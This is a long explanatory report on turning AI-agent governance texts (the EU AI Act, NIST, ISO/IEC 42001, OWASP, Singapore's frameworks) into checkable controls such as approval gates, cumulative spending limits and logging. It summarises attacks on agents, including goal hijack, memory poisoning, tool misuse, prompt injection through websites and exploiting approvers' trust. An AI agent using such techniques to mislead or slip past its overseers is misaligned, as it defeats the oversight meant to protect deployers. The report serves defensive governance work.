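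The AI Act was due to apply before the standards were ready, and Data Protection Report notes that the postponement gives the standards committee time to publish. But the standards will be of limited use to deployers, because the presumption of conformity covers requirements for the system, such as those in Articles 9 and 14, and not the deployer's duties in Article 26. Finished standards may well give the German company a better agent with clearer instructions, but the company will still have to decide how many recruiters to assign. A standard can also describe how to choose a threshold without supplying one, which would leave providers to choose it themselves.

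### NIST's framework, and the agent controls it has not finished

NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, before most companies used agents. It lists outcomes under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). An organisation that follows it defines and documents its processes for human oversight and monitors its systems in production. It also has mechanisms to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and makes somebody responsible for using them.

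NIST's framework sensibly lists what an organisation should decide, but leaves the decisions to the organisation. NIST states that it does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. The deployer decides who may deactivate the agent and whether that should take ten seconds or a day. The framework also has no specific rules for an agent's tool permissions.

Federal agencies must use NIST's security catalogue, SP 800-53, while other organisations can choose to. Its controls are specific enough that the details they leave open appear as explicit blanks for the organisation to fill in. For example, the control on keeping audit records requires an organisation to retain them for an "organization-defined time period".

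NIST addresses the blanks with overlays, which are versions of the catalogue for one kind of technology. Whoever writes an overlay selects the relevant controls and modifies them, and can also set the values in the blanks, according to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* calls overlays "fully-specified sets" of controls. An overlay for agents might set how long a deployer keeps a record of each tool call, and it would be the closest thing in American guidance to a ready-made list of controls.

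NIST has not yet published security control overlays for AI agents. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS), still lists single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases. (The project was called COSAiS until October 2026, when NIST dropped "AI" from the name because of an executive order.) The only outline NIST has released, *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), covers predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applications. It assumes that the organisation already has SP 800-53's moderate-impact set of security controls in place, which many small companies don't. The finished overlays will be optional, and NIST invites organisations to borrow "as many – or as few – suggestions" as suit them.

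NIST's other work on agents is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it launched an initiative covering industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity, according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. In the same month, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked the public basic questions, such as "How do AI agents differ from other forms of software agents?" Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the project would examine how to trace an agent's action to the agent's identity, and then to the person who delegated the permission.

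A deployer can limit an agent's permissions before the outcome is known. NIST pointed out in an August post that the technology for narrowly scoped credentials already exists, although broad access remains common. So the deployer can already set up the hiring agent's login without access to payroll.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the OWASP list

ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. The standard is voluntary, but independent auditors can certify a company against it. A customer can also require the certificate in a contract, which makes the standard binding on the company in practice.

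Under the standard, the company assesses its own risks, compares its controls with a list in an annex, and writes a statement explaining which it has adopted or left out. It must decide when to record event logs, and must record them at least while the system is in use. Guidance in another annex covers human reviewers with the authority to override the system. The standard sets no spending limit, retention period or list of forbidden tools, so the company still has to translate the requirements into technical controls, as Koch and Wellbrock describe. A certificate is decent evidence that a company has a procedure for choosing controls, but a job applicant can't learn from it whether a person sees a rejection before it is sent.

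OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* is organised around the ways agents fail, and it is not binding. According to Fidelis Security, more than 100 practitioners, researchers and vendor teams contributed, and each entry describes the risk, common patterns and example attacks, and gives steps to reduce the risk. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* reproduces entries such as goal hijack, in which an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do, and memory poisoning. Other entries, listed in Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here*, cover the misuse of tools and the abuse of privileges.

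One entry, human-agent trust exploitation, deals directly with oversight. Straiker's *OWASP just released its first top 10 for agentic AI* describes how it can be the last step in an attack: an attacker hijacks the agent's goal, the agent misuses a tool, the failure spreads, and the people who should catch it trust the agent's confident output. An approval gate alone is weak protection because the attacker may control what the approver reads.

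OWASP goes beyond least privilege in limiting permissions. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* explains its principle of "least agency", under which an agent gets only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The hiring agent may need to rank candidates but probably doesn't need to send the rejections itself. The principle can help a company start discussing what an agent needs, but it can't settle the question, because a busy recruitment team will believe that the agent needs to send the emails.

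Straiker, Aikido and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so they benefit if the list alarms people. Deployers also can't tell from the list which of the ten risks matters most for their own agents.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* is the most detailed of these texts on how to run an agent. The government launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry's announcement, presents it as guidance for organisations that build agents or buy them. It carries no penalties. It has four dimensions:

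- Assess and bound the risks upfront: choose tasks that suit an agent, and limit its tools, data and autonomy.
- Make humans meaningfully accountable: divide responsibility between teams and vendors, and decide where a person must approve.
- Implement technical controls and processes: build limits into the system, test before launch, roll the agent out gradually and monitor it.
- Enable end-user responsibility: tell users what the agent can do and whom to contact, and train staff who work with it.

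Some of the advice under these headings is close to a control. IMDA recommends that each agent have its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department, and that its permissions expire and not pass to other agents. Monitoring should concentrate on risky activities such as payments and database changes, and nobody should be able to delete the record of a failure. A serious alert might halt the agent until a person has looked at it. The system should refuse an action by default if the approver is unreachable, which is specific enough for an engineer to implement directly.

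IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. Baker McKenzie says the revision gives deployers clearer practical guidance, which is fair, particularly on choosing controls and reviewing changes. IMDA now explains when to prefer fixed rules in software, especially for higher-risk actions, and when a model-based check works better, such as for harmful content that no fixed rule can define. It also says that a small edit to a prompt may need only a light review, while a new model or more autonomy may require a full one. IMDA also added case studies from companies and expanded its risk factors to include system complexity and reliance on outside vendors.

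The revision added two metrics for human oversight: how often reviewers reject or modify what the agent proposes, and how long they take. IMDA warns that a low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping but doesn't say how low. If a recruiter overrides 2 of a hiring agent's 400 rejections, her override rate is 0.5%. She caught every mistake if the agent made only 2, but missed 18 if it made 20. The override rate is worth collecting, but a deployer needs to know how often the agent is wrong before using it.

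### Human oversight in six texts

| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it expects on human oversight | What the deployer must still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law; high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Competent people with authority to override and stop the system | Who they are, how many cases each handles, whether they act before or after the agent |
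| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Defined and documented oversight processes | The processes themselves and the level of risk to accept |
| NIST overlays for agents | Proposed; voluntary when finished | No published controls yet | Everything, for now |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, or binding by contract | Reviewers who can override, where the organisation's own assessment calls for them | Which decisions they review and how closely |
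| OWASP list | Voluntary | Protection against people trusting an agent too much | Which actions need confirmation, and what evidence the approver sees |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, with audits of the reviewers | What counts as high-stakes, and which override rate is worrying |

The entries in the last column overlap heavily. A company that has decided who reviews the hiring agent's rejections, when they do it, and what authority they have can reuse most of that decision for every text in the table. It then needs to check for stricter details, such as the Act's requirement to keep logs for six months.

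### New rules and proposals in 2026

The American rules and bills from 2026 mostly cover particular decisions or who is responsible for an agent, and contain little about how to build a control.

In the autumn, California adopted a binding rule that bars AI systems from disciplining or firing workers on their own (Hale, 2026, *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*). An employer whose agent handles staff records should first check how much a manager must do for a decision not to be the AI's alone, because a manager who confirms fifty dismissals in ten minutes has, in a sense, taken part in each one.

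Another Californian bill, SB 903, is more specific. Nonalgorithmic describes it as allowing an AI to score a screening questionnaire but not to decide what the score means. A developer could implement most of this without legal advice, by having the software calculate the score and show it to a clinician without interpreting it.

In June, US Senator Mark Warner released a draft AI AGENT Act, which is not law. According to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, he wants a federal registry of trusted agents and wants agents to act like fiduciaries, who must put their client's interests first. It would be easier to check whether an agent is registered than whether it is loyal, since courts have argued for centuries over what loyalty requires of human fiduciaries.

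Delaware has proposed a new type of corporate entity for autonomous agents (PYMNTS, *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*, 2026). Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that essential gaps in legal liability remain, especially for the developers of the underlying models. A deployer therefore can't assume that its vendor will pay when an agent causes a financial loss. IMDA advises companies to cover security arrangements, performance guarantees and data protection in the vendor's contract, and to reconsider the deployment if the contract leaves gaps they can't tolerate.

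## Rewriting a requirement as a control that can be checked

In April 2026, Koch published a method for turning requirements like "assign human oversight" into controls that an engineer can build. It is an untested design proposal, applied only to the invented procurement agent described earlier, and the paper has no evidence that teams using it build better controls. Koch also worked from public summaries of the ISO standards, not their individual clauses. Even so, the method divides a vague task into smaller questions, most of which somebody in the company can answer.

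### Koch's five steps

1. Take one objective from a standard or company policy, such as "ensure access is authorized and auditable".
2. Rewrite it as a control with seven parts, including who acts, what they do and under which condition.
3. Judge whether software could enforce the control while the agent is running.
4. Assign the control to one or more layers.
5. Name the evidence the control will leave and the person who answers for it.

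The layers differ mainly in when they take effect. In the governance layer, the company sets limits, exceptions and ownership. At design time, it chooses the agent's tools and permissions. Runtime controls check actions as the agent attempts them, and the assurance layer covers monitoring, audits and incident reviews. Koch's default is to send ambiguous or high-impact decisions to a person.

The fifth step is probably worth doing even though the seven parts already include evidence and an owner, because a busy team can easily build a working check and leave both blank.

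### The seven parts of a control

Koch writes a control as a tuple, which is an ordered list where each position has a fixed meaning:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

Here is one way to fill it in for the requirement "purchases above EUR 5,000 require human approval":

| Symbol | Part | Entry for the spending rule |
|---|---|---|
| a | Actor: the person, agent or sub-agent that acts | The procurement agent, acting for a named employee |
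| x | Action: the kind of action | Sending a purchase order |
| r | Resource: what the control protects, or the outside effect it governs | The company's commitment to pay a vendor |
| φ | Condition: the circumstances that trigger the decision | The total, with tax and delivery, is above EUR 5,000, and no authorised person has approved this order |
| δ | Decision: allow, deny, escalate, only log, or rewrite the action | Escalate: hold the order for an approver, and cancel it if nobody answers within two working days |
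| ε | Evidence: the record the control leaves | The approval or refusal, the order as the approver saw it, the requester's identity, and the time |
| o | Owner: who answers for the control | The head of procurement |

Koch supplies the limit, the approval gate and most of the evidence. A company would have to choose the other entries itself, with very little guidance from the original sentence. For example, an order for EUR 4,500 before tax costs EUR 5,400 with 20% tax, so an engineer who counts tax would hold it and one who doesn't would let it through. The sentence also requires a "human" but doesn't exclude the employee who asked for the chairs, so that employee could approve their own request.

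The approval has to apply to the exact order the manager saw. Suppose a manager approves twenty chairs for EUR 5,200, and the agent then changes the quantity to 200. If the software checks only for an approval with the right order number, it will send the larger order. It should compare the order it is about to send with the copy the manager saw, which is why the evidence includes that copy.

The owner and the approver can be different people. A budget holder might approve the chairs, while the head of procurement decides whether EUR 5,000 is still a sensible limit and sorts out the problem when approvals pile up.

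### Deciding what software can enforce while the agent runs

Some requirements can't be turned into a runtime check, however carefully a team fills in the tuple. Koch provides a rubric with six criteria for recognising them. The table applies it to the spending rule and to the requirement that supplier ranking should be "fair, explainable, and contestable":

| Criterion | Orders above EUR 5,000 | Supplier ranking |
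|---|---|---|
| Timing of harm: must the company prevent it in advance? | Yes, a sent order may bind the company | Mostly no, since a pattern of unfairness appears over many rankings |
| Observability: can software see what it needs before the action? | Yes, the amounts are in the order | No, it would also need the results of past rankings and complaints |
| Crispness: can someone write an exact rule? | Yes, it compares two numbers | No, people disagree about what is fair |
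| Judgement: how much does the decision need? | Little, because the software only decides whether to ask someone | A great deal |
| Reversibility: how hard is a mistake to undo? | Often hard once the vendor has accepted | Easier, since a buyer can change the ranking before ordering |
| Evidence: is the outcome easy to record and attribute? | Yes, there is an approval or there isn't | Less so, because a vendor may dispute the audit's measure of fairness |

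Koch considers a requirement a strong candidate for runtime enforcement only if software can observe the event beforehand, the rule is exact enough, the business can tolerate the interruption, and a later review would come too late.

Koch describes the criteria as heuristic, and the rubric has no weights or pass mark, so two teams can still score the same requirement differently. If a vendor accepts free cancellations for a day, one team might hold large orders for review before sending them, while another sends them and reviews them that afternoon. But the teams would at least know they disagreed about reversibility, and they could settle it by reading the vendor's terms.

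The software may be able to read the total from the order, but if the agent typed it there, the check depends on the agent's arithmetic. A safer check would recalculate the total from the quantities and the catalogue prices.

### The procurement agent's five requirements

Koch rates five requirements for the procurement agent and assigns each to one or more layers:

| Requirement | Suitability for runtime enforcement | Main controls |
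|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders | High | A restricted vendor directory, and a check of the vendor's number before the agent creates an order |
| Purchases above EUR 5,000 require human approval | High | An approval gate that checks the amount and the requester's delegated authority |
| The agent may access only the systems it needs for procurement | High to medium | A login with narrow permissions, and checks on particular tools and actions |
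| Supplier ranking should remain fair, explainable and contestable | Low | The design of the ranking, periodic audits, and human review of exceptions |
| Every action that changes something must be attributable and replayable | Medium to high | Logging while the agent runs, then retention and replay |

The company can settle most of the access requirement before the agent starts. Deciding which systems are "necessary" takes judgement, but the company does this when it sets up the login, not before every tool call. Limiting access also makes the vendor rule easier to enforce, as Koch points out. If the agent had a general email account as well as the ordering tool, it could agree a purchase with an unapproved vendor by email, and the check in the ordering system would never run.

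To meet the replay requirement, logging has to happen at runtime, because nobody can reliably reconstruct a missing log afterwards. For each action, Koch wants a record of the actor, the tool calls, their inputs and results, and what the policy checks decided. Somebody then has to keep these records and be able to work through them after an incident.

Supplier ranking is different because one ranking rarely contains enough information to show that it is unfair. If the agent ranks a small vendor third for an order of desks, that may be correct because the vendor charges more. But if the same vendor came third in forty rankings and had the lowest price in fifteen of them, something may be wrong. An auditor with a year of data can find this pattern, and then has to judge whether something such as two late deliveries justifies it. Software could enforce an exact rule instead, such as "a small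 vendor must always be in the top two", but that would be a quota, and the company had asked for fairness.

So auditors and human reviewers have to check compliance with the requirement, although the company can still make parts of it specific. Software could refuse to release a shortlist that lacks each vendor's price, delivery time and score. A named buyer could have ten working days to answer a vendor's complaint. Koch lists an explanation template, a register of exceptions and a periodic audit report as evidence. The template alone proves little, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any ranking. The auditor should therefore recalculate some of the rankings from the underlying data.

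### Two orders of EUR 3,000

The spending rule limits the size of each order but not the total spent with a vendor in a day. If the agent orders EUR 3,000 of desks in the morning and EUR 3,000 of chairs from the same vendor in the afternoon, the software sends both because each order is below the limit. The company has then spent EUR 6,000 without a person approving any of it.

This can happen without anyone cheating, for example when two employees make separate requests or the agent orders the furniture in two batches because that is simpler. An employee who knows the limit can also split a purchase deliberately, as with the divided invoice described earlier.

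Like a limit on single refunds, the rule examines one action at a time. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that many of the violations organisations worry about are properties of a sequence of actions. Reading a confidential database may be fine, and so may sending an email to a customer, but doing one after the other may leak data. They write a policy as a function with four inputs:

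π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity, P is the path of steps it has taken so far in its task, and s\* is its proposed next action. Σ holds facts shared across all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the proposed action would break the policy, and for most practical rules it is 0 or 1. An ordinary permission uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. The EUR 5,000 rule also uses the amount and any approval of that order, but not earlier purchases.

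To repair the rule, the company can replace the limit on each order with a cumulative one. The agent must wait for approval if

c + S > EUR 5,000

where c is the cost of the new order and S is the cost of all orders to the same vendor in the previous 24 hours that no person has approved. In the morning, c is 3,000 and S is 0, so the desks go through. In the afternoon, c is 3,000 and S is 3,000, which makes 6,000, and the software holds the chairs. The approver should see both orders, since the chairs look harmless alone.

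S leaves out approved orders because otherwise, after a manager had approved an order for EUR 8,000, even a EUR 50 box of pens from the same vendor would need another approval that day.

The old rule needed only the order in front of it and its approval status. The new one needs more data:

- A single identifier for each vendor. If one firm has two vendor numbers, it gets two limits.
- The full cost of every recent order in one currency, calculated in the same way.
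- The exact time of each order. A limit that resets at midnight would miss an order at 23:50 followed by another at 00:10.
- The status of each order, so that the software can leave out cancelled and approved ones.
- Orders from every agent that can buy for the company, and from employees too if they share the limit.

The last item means that an agent's own history isn't enough. If separate agents ordered the desks and the chairs, neither agent's path contains both orders, so the running total has to be in the shared state Σ. The software doesn't need to reread every past action. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping a small set of values up to date, such as counters and whether someone has given approval.

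If two agents check the shared total at the same moment, both may read S as 0 and send their orders. The software can prevent this by handling checks for the same vendor one at a time and adding each order to the total before sending it. Kaptein and colleagues describe an existing product, built by a company where two of them work, that may miss violations when many agents act at once because its shared information can lag slightly behind events. They note that stricter coordination has drawbacks, but these are probably acceptable for a company that places a few hundred orders a day.

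Even the repaired rule would miss an order for EUR 3,000 on Monday and another for EUR 3,000 on Wednesday. A 30-day window would catch those orders, but it would also stop a company that buys EUR 1,500 of paper from one vendor every week, because the fourth order would bring the total to EUR 6,000. Neither window would catch someone who buys half the furniture from each of two vendors. The software could catch that only if every order carried a project or budget code and employees entered it honestly.

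Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new rule without letting it block anything and checking its results against a representative sample of past activity. The procurement team could try one-day, one-week and one-month windows on last year's orders and count how many ordinary purchases each would have held up.

### Three ways to write rules for a machine

Software can't apply a tuple written in a meeting note, so somebody has to make it machine-readable. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a structured file that accompanies each deployed agent. Each rule in the file closely resembles Koch's tuple. It has a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect (allow, deny or require escalation), and it can list the evidence it needs. Each card lists one owner, so a company that wants a separate owner for each rule would have to record them elsewhere.

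Mavračić's example for a bank's payments agent shows how exact these rules can be. One rule allows payments of up to 2,000 if the customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is below 0.70, and the agent has paid the recipient before, among other conditions. Another escalates payments of 1,000 or more to new recipients. But none of the three payment rules printed in the paper covers a low-risk payment of 2,500 to a familiar recipient, or one of 500 to a new recipient. The outcome would depend on another rule or a default. Mavračić provides software that checks a card for missing fields, impossible dates and similar errors, but the checks described in the paper don't detect gaps between conditions.

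The bank's card also has a detector that reacts to more than three payments in an hour. It wouldn't flag two orders of EUR 3,000, because it counts payments and doesn't add up their value. A company could write the cumulative limit into a card's condition, but other software would still have to calculate the running total.

Rules over whole sequences of actions, as Kaptein and colleagues propose, handle split purchases more naturally. They suggest offering compliance staff a library of templates, so that someone could choose "approval required" and fill in the type of action and the limit without programming. Their framework becomes harder to use when rules return probabilities. To combine several rules, they calculate the chance that an action breaks at least one of them:

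v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

Ten rules that each return 0.1 give a combined score of about 0.65, so together they could block an action that none would block alone. The formula treats the rules as independent, although several may depend on the same fact. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that current scores measure seriousness and are not yet tested probabilities. A yes-or-no check is easier to defend for a spending limit.

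*Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) uses a language model to extract rules from a company's design documents and sort them into acceptable and unacceptable inputs and outputs. Software then turns the rules and some examples into a prompt for another model, which judges the agent's inputs and outputs. Security engineers review the prompt before anyone uses it.

This can cover rules that depend on meaning, such as "reject requests unrelated to human resources", which are hard to write as a comparison of two numbers. But on 100 test inputs and 100 test outputs for each of two applications, the most accurate judging model classified only 68% to 73% correctly. Kholkar and Ahuja consider this useful as a first line of defence, which is reasonable for filtering odd requests. It would be a poor way to enforce the EUR 5,000 limit, because ordinary software can compare two numbers without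 error. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, 2026) recommends moving some limits out of prompts and into fixed checks as prompts grow too long to edit safely. In its accounts-payable example, the agent may schedule a payment only if the amount and the vendor's identity are within registered limits. Otherwise, it can only propose the payment.

### How accurately models translate policies

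Writing rules by hand is slow, so several research groups have asked language models to do it. A model has to find the rules in a document, write them as working code, and keep their meaning. Researchers have measured all three, but the measures are too different to rank the systems.

Models often miss rules when extracting them from documents. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, compared automatically extracted rules with passages that human annotators had marked. Their system found at least one rule in 55% of the marked passages from the EU AI Act and 76% of those from the US health privacy rule under HIPAA. In Kholkar and Ahuja's study, the best model found 53.3% of the rules that security engineers had identified for a human resources application, and 19.4% for a security operations application. Newer models may well do better. Human reviewers can correct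 a bad rule in a draft more easily than they can notice a missing one.

The wording of the source also limits how testable a model can make a control. A model in Datla and colleagues' system classified 85.7% of the distinct rules from HIPAA as suitable for an objective pass-or-fail test, but only 33.3% of those from the AI Act. This is consistent with the Act's reliance on words like "appropriate", which even a better model couldn't make exact without inventing a threshold. Datla and colleagues also report that their system sometimes dropped qualifiers or confused "may", "should" and "shall", which could turn a permission into a duty.

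Even instructions written for software agents often omit details needed to check compliance. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the files that developers in 64 popular projects use to instruct coding agents. Of the 1,361 policies they found, 83% concerned something that software could observe, but only 26.4% of these observable policies named every command, file or pattern needed to write the check. "Run the full test suite before committing", for example, doesn't identify the command that runs the tests. About 16% of all the policies depended on several events, like the cumulative spending limit. These were the least complete, and 95% of them needed information from the project or the current task.

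Once a model has the necessary context, it can usually write code that runs. A model translated all 607 of the policies that Zheng and colleagues' system could enforce, at about three cents each, and only two needed a second attempt. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) translated written access rules into Rego, a language for such policies. The system rejected 96 of 485 statements as too ambiguous or not clearly about permissions, and produced valid code for 371 of the remaining 389. The reported success rate of 95.3% counts only the accepted statements, and the rate for all 485 is 76%.

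Valid code can still enforce the wrong rule. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's system generated two tests for each policy. The code passed 98.9% of the tests in which it should refuse a request and 82.2% of those in which it should allow one. The first figure is less impressive than it looks because the code refuses anything it has no rule for. A policy that refused everything would score 100% on those tests. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most of the failures on permitted requests to badly generated tests. If they are right, the tests can't establish whether the code is correct. The system also derives the tests and the code from the same reading of the original sentence, so the tests can miss a misreading.

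Zheng and colleagues tested meaning more directly, using recorded agent sessions for 38 of their rules. The translated rules detected 77.2% of 114 violations. The system wrongly interfered with permitted work 18 times, 17 of them because a rule was too broad. When the researchers showed the translating model the missed violations and let it revise its rules once, detection rose to 94.7%. This is encouraging for teams that learn from incidents, but the improvement was measured on the same sessions, so it doesn't show how the revised rules would handle new ones.

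*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a hidden mistranslation. The researchers had a model translate an airline's customer service policy into rules five separate times. Each rule had to refer to a numbered requirement, and a model described the rule in plain language without seeing the original, so that the system could compare the description with the original. The researchers also revised each translation until it agreed with a model acting as judge on every decision in a set of recorded conversations, except where they concluded that the judge was wrong.

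All five translations passed these checks, but they performed differently on three new tasks, each attempted five times. Two translations completed all 15 attempts, as did a policy written by hand, and the worst completed 10. Seven of the eight failures across the five translations came from one task, in which the rules blocked a cancellation that the airline allowed. The model's main error was requiring customers to give a covered reason for every cancellation, when that condition applied only to cancellations covered by travel insurance.

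The recorded conversations could not have revealed this error. They contained three attempted cancellations, all of which the judge had labelled as violations, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have matched all three labels. The procurement team could make the same mistake if it tested a translated spending rule only on orders that needed approval. A rule that held every order would pass that test, and the team would discover the error when the agent asked a manager to approve a small order, such as a box of pens.

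## Choosing controls from an agent's capabilities and risks

Even a team that can write precise rules has to decide which ones its agent needs. An agent that only searches the web doesn't need a spending limit, while one that can delete database tables needs protections that a purchasing agent doesn't. The Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework, which Khoo and colleagues set out in December 2025, is a method for choosing controls. The team lists what its agent can do, looks up what could go wrong, drops the risks that matter little in its setting, and adopts the recommended controls for the rest. GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, maintains the framework online.

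### What the framework contains

The team examines three elements of its system. The components are the model, instructions, tools and memory described earlier. The design covers how several agents divide the work, what access each one has, and how people monitor them. The capabilities are the actions the system can carry out on its own, and the framework has 13 of them in three groups:

- **Cognitive:** planning, delegating work to other agents, and choosing between tools.
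- **Interaction:** conversation, images and sound, official communication, business transactions, web search, operating a computer's screen and keyboard, and other software interfaces.
- **Operational:** running code, managing files and data, and changing system settings.

Each element can fail in three ways. The agent may make a mistake on its own, an outsider may manipulate it, or a tool or resource it relies on may malfunction. The framework then lists nine hazards, or kinds of harm that can result. Four concern security: damage to data, applications, networks, or the system that controls access. The other five concern safety: illegal activity, hateful or discriminatory content, other inappropriate content, harm to users, and false information.

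A risk combines an element, a failure mode and at least one hazard. For example, an agent that manages data (the element) may repeatedly send the same slow query (the failure mode, here agent failure) until the database stops responding (the hazard, here harm to an application). Some combinations make no sense, so Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support.

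GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register* contains 46 risks and 88 controls. Eighteen of the risks come from components and design, which every agent has, and the other 28 come from particular capabilities. Each control should make a failure less likely or less harmful, and GovTech Singapore's *Controls for agentic systems* sorts the controls into three levels:

- **Level 0 (cardinal):** the team must adopt the control as it stands and can't waive it.
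- **Level 1 (standard):** the team adopts the control or adapts it sensibly.
- **Level 2 (best practice):** the team considers the control, especially for a high-risk system.

### Why it starts from capabilities

As noted earlier, Khoo and colleagues object to writing rules for each product because many products do the same thing and one product can do many things. GovTech Singapore's *Introducing the ARC Framework* defines an agent as having a capability only when it has both the action and whatever enables it, so an agent that can open a terminal but has no permission to run commands can't execute code. This definition rewards least privilege, because a team that withdraws the permission also removes the capability and two code-related risks from its assessment.

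Capabilities are also easier for non-specialists to discuss. A finance director may have no view on a particular software connector but can say whether an agent should be able to make payments. Because risks accumulate with capabilities, the same process produces a longer list of risks for a powerful agent than for a simple one.

The categories are too broad to distinguish an agent that can spend EUR 50 from one that can spend EUR 1 million. Both have the "business transactions" capability, and the framework relies on scoring to separate them. It also treats risks one at a time, although some dangers come from a combination of capabilities, such as reading customer records and sending email. Khoo and colleagues class such combinations as residual risk, which leaves each team to spot them on its own.

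### From web search to three controls

Khoo and colleagues' first worked example is an invented agent called Researcher. A user asks it a question, and it clarifies the scope, makes a plan, searches the web and writes a report. One of its risks, RISK-034, goes through the framework like this:

1. **Capability.** The agent searches the web, which brings in two risks, malicious websites and unreliable ones.
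2. **Risk.** RISK-034 is prompt injection through a malicious website. The failure mode is external manipulation, and any of the nine hazards could follow.
3. **Score.** Khoo and colleagues give it 4 out of 5 for impact, because the harm could spread beyond the system and damage the company's reputation. Likelihood gets 5, because the attack has worked in real cases and the attacker needs no access to the agent.
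4. **Threshold.** The invented company deals with any risk that scores at least 3 for impact and at least 4 for likelihood, so this one is "relevant".
5. **Controls.** The register recommends fetching results through a structured search service instead of copying whole web pages (CTRL-0061, level 0), filtering inputs for prompt injection (CTRL-0062, level 0), and preferring results from verified, high-quality sites (CTRL-0063, level 1).
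6. **Residual risk.** A filter that learned from old attacks may miss a new one, and a search result in a tidy format can still contain a planted instruction. The team decides whether it can accept what remains.

The third step needs the most judgement. GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* describes the scales in more detail than the paper does. An impact of 2 means a loss below $10,000 and no harm to people. An impact of 3 means a loss of $10,000 to $100,000 or minor, reversible harm, 4 means a loss of up to $1 million, and 5 means anything worse. A likelihood of 3 means the risk may occur under certain circumstances, 4 means people have observed it in comparable systems, and 5 means it happens regularly in similar systems.

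GovTech tells organisations to recalibrate these bands, and they should, since a loss of $90,000 could close a small firm. The likelihood scale also has no time period, so a failure that happens once in a thousand tasks could get a low score from someone picturing one task and a high score from someone picturing a year. For impact, the team has to score the failure as a whole rather than a single action. In the earlier refund example, one mistaken refund of EUR 50 would score 2 at most, while the whole weekend's loss of EUR 20,000 would score 3.

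### The research agent's relevant risks

According to the main text of the paper, Researcher has 38 applicable risks. After scoring, 10 are relevant, and these bring 17 controls. The paper's appendix shows the individual scores, but only nine risks there meet both thresholds:

| Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISK-003: the model is not capable or reliable enough | 4 | 4 | 4 |
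| RISK-007: tools don't check their inputs | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| RISK-012: errors spread from one agent to the next | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| RISK-024: undesirable content | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| RISK-025: unqualified medical, legal or financial advice | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| RISK-026: controversial content | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| RISK-028: made-up content | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| RISK-034: prompt injection through websites | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| RISK-035: unreliable websites | 4 | 5 | 1 |

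The controls do add up to 17. The reasons for dropping the other risks are mostly convincing. For instance, excessive permissions score 1 for both impact and likelihood because this agent has no restricted data to access.

Changing one score by a single point can remove several controls. Suppose a second assessor gives RISK-003 a likelihood of 3, perhaps because the company has bought a better model. The risk then falls below the threshold, which removes four controls: reading the developer's published safety information about the model, comparing several models before deployment, requiring human approval for high-impact actions, and logging everything the model reads and writes. No other relevant risk requires these controls, so the agent now has 13 controls and no general log.

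Two of those four, the comparison and the log, are level 0. GovTech describes level 0 controls as impossible to waive, but in the worked example they apply only if someone has scored a risk highly enough. A deployer would be wise to keep a short list of controls for every agent, regardless of its scores, and logging is an obvious candidate. GovTech Singapore's *About the ARC Framework*, which covers an earlier version of the framework, describes a shorter list of baseline controls that an organisation could enforce for all systems and a longer one for its most critical systems.

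Five of the nine relevant risks have a likelihood of exactly 4. An assessor who scored every likelihood one point lower would keep only four risks and eight controls, fewer than half.

By comparison, the choice of threshold hardly matters for this agent. GovTech gives three sample thresholds for organisations with different appetites for risk, and the table applies them to the paper's scores:

| Organisation's stance | It deals with a risk if | Relevant risks | Controls |
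|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative (such as a hospital or bank) | Impact and likelihood are both at least 3, or impact is at least 4 | 9 | 17 |
| Moderate (such as an online shop) | Impact and likelihood are both at least 3 | 9 | 17 |
| Aggressive (such as an early start-up) | Impact is at least 4 and likelihood at least 3, or impact is 5 | 8 | 16 |

For this agent, choosing between these rows could change one control, while a disagreement between two assessors could change nine. Other agents may have more risks near the threshold.

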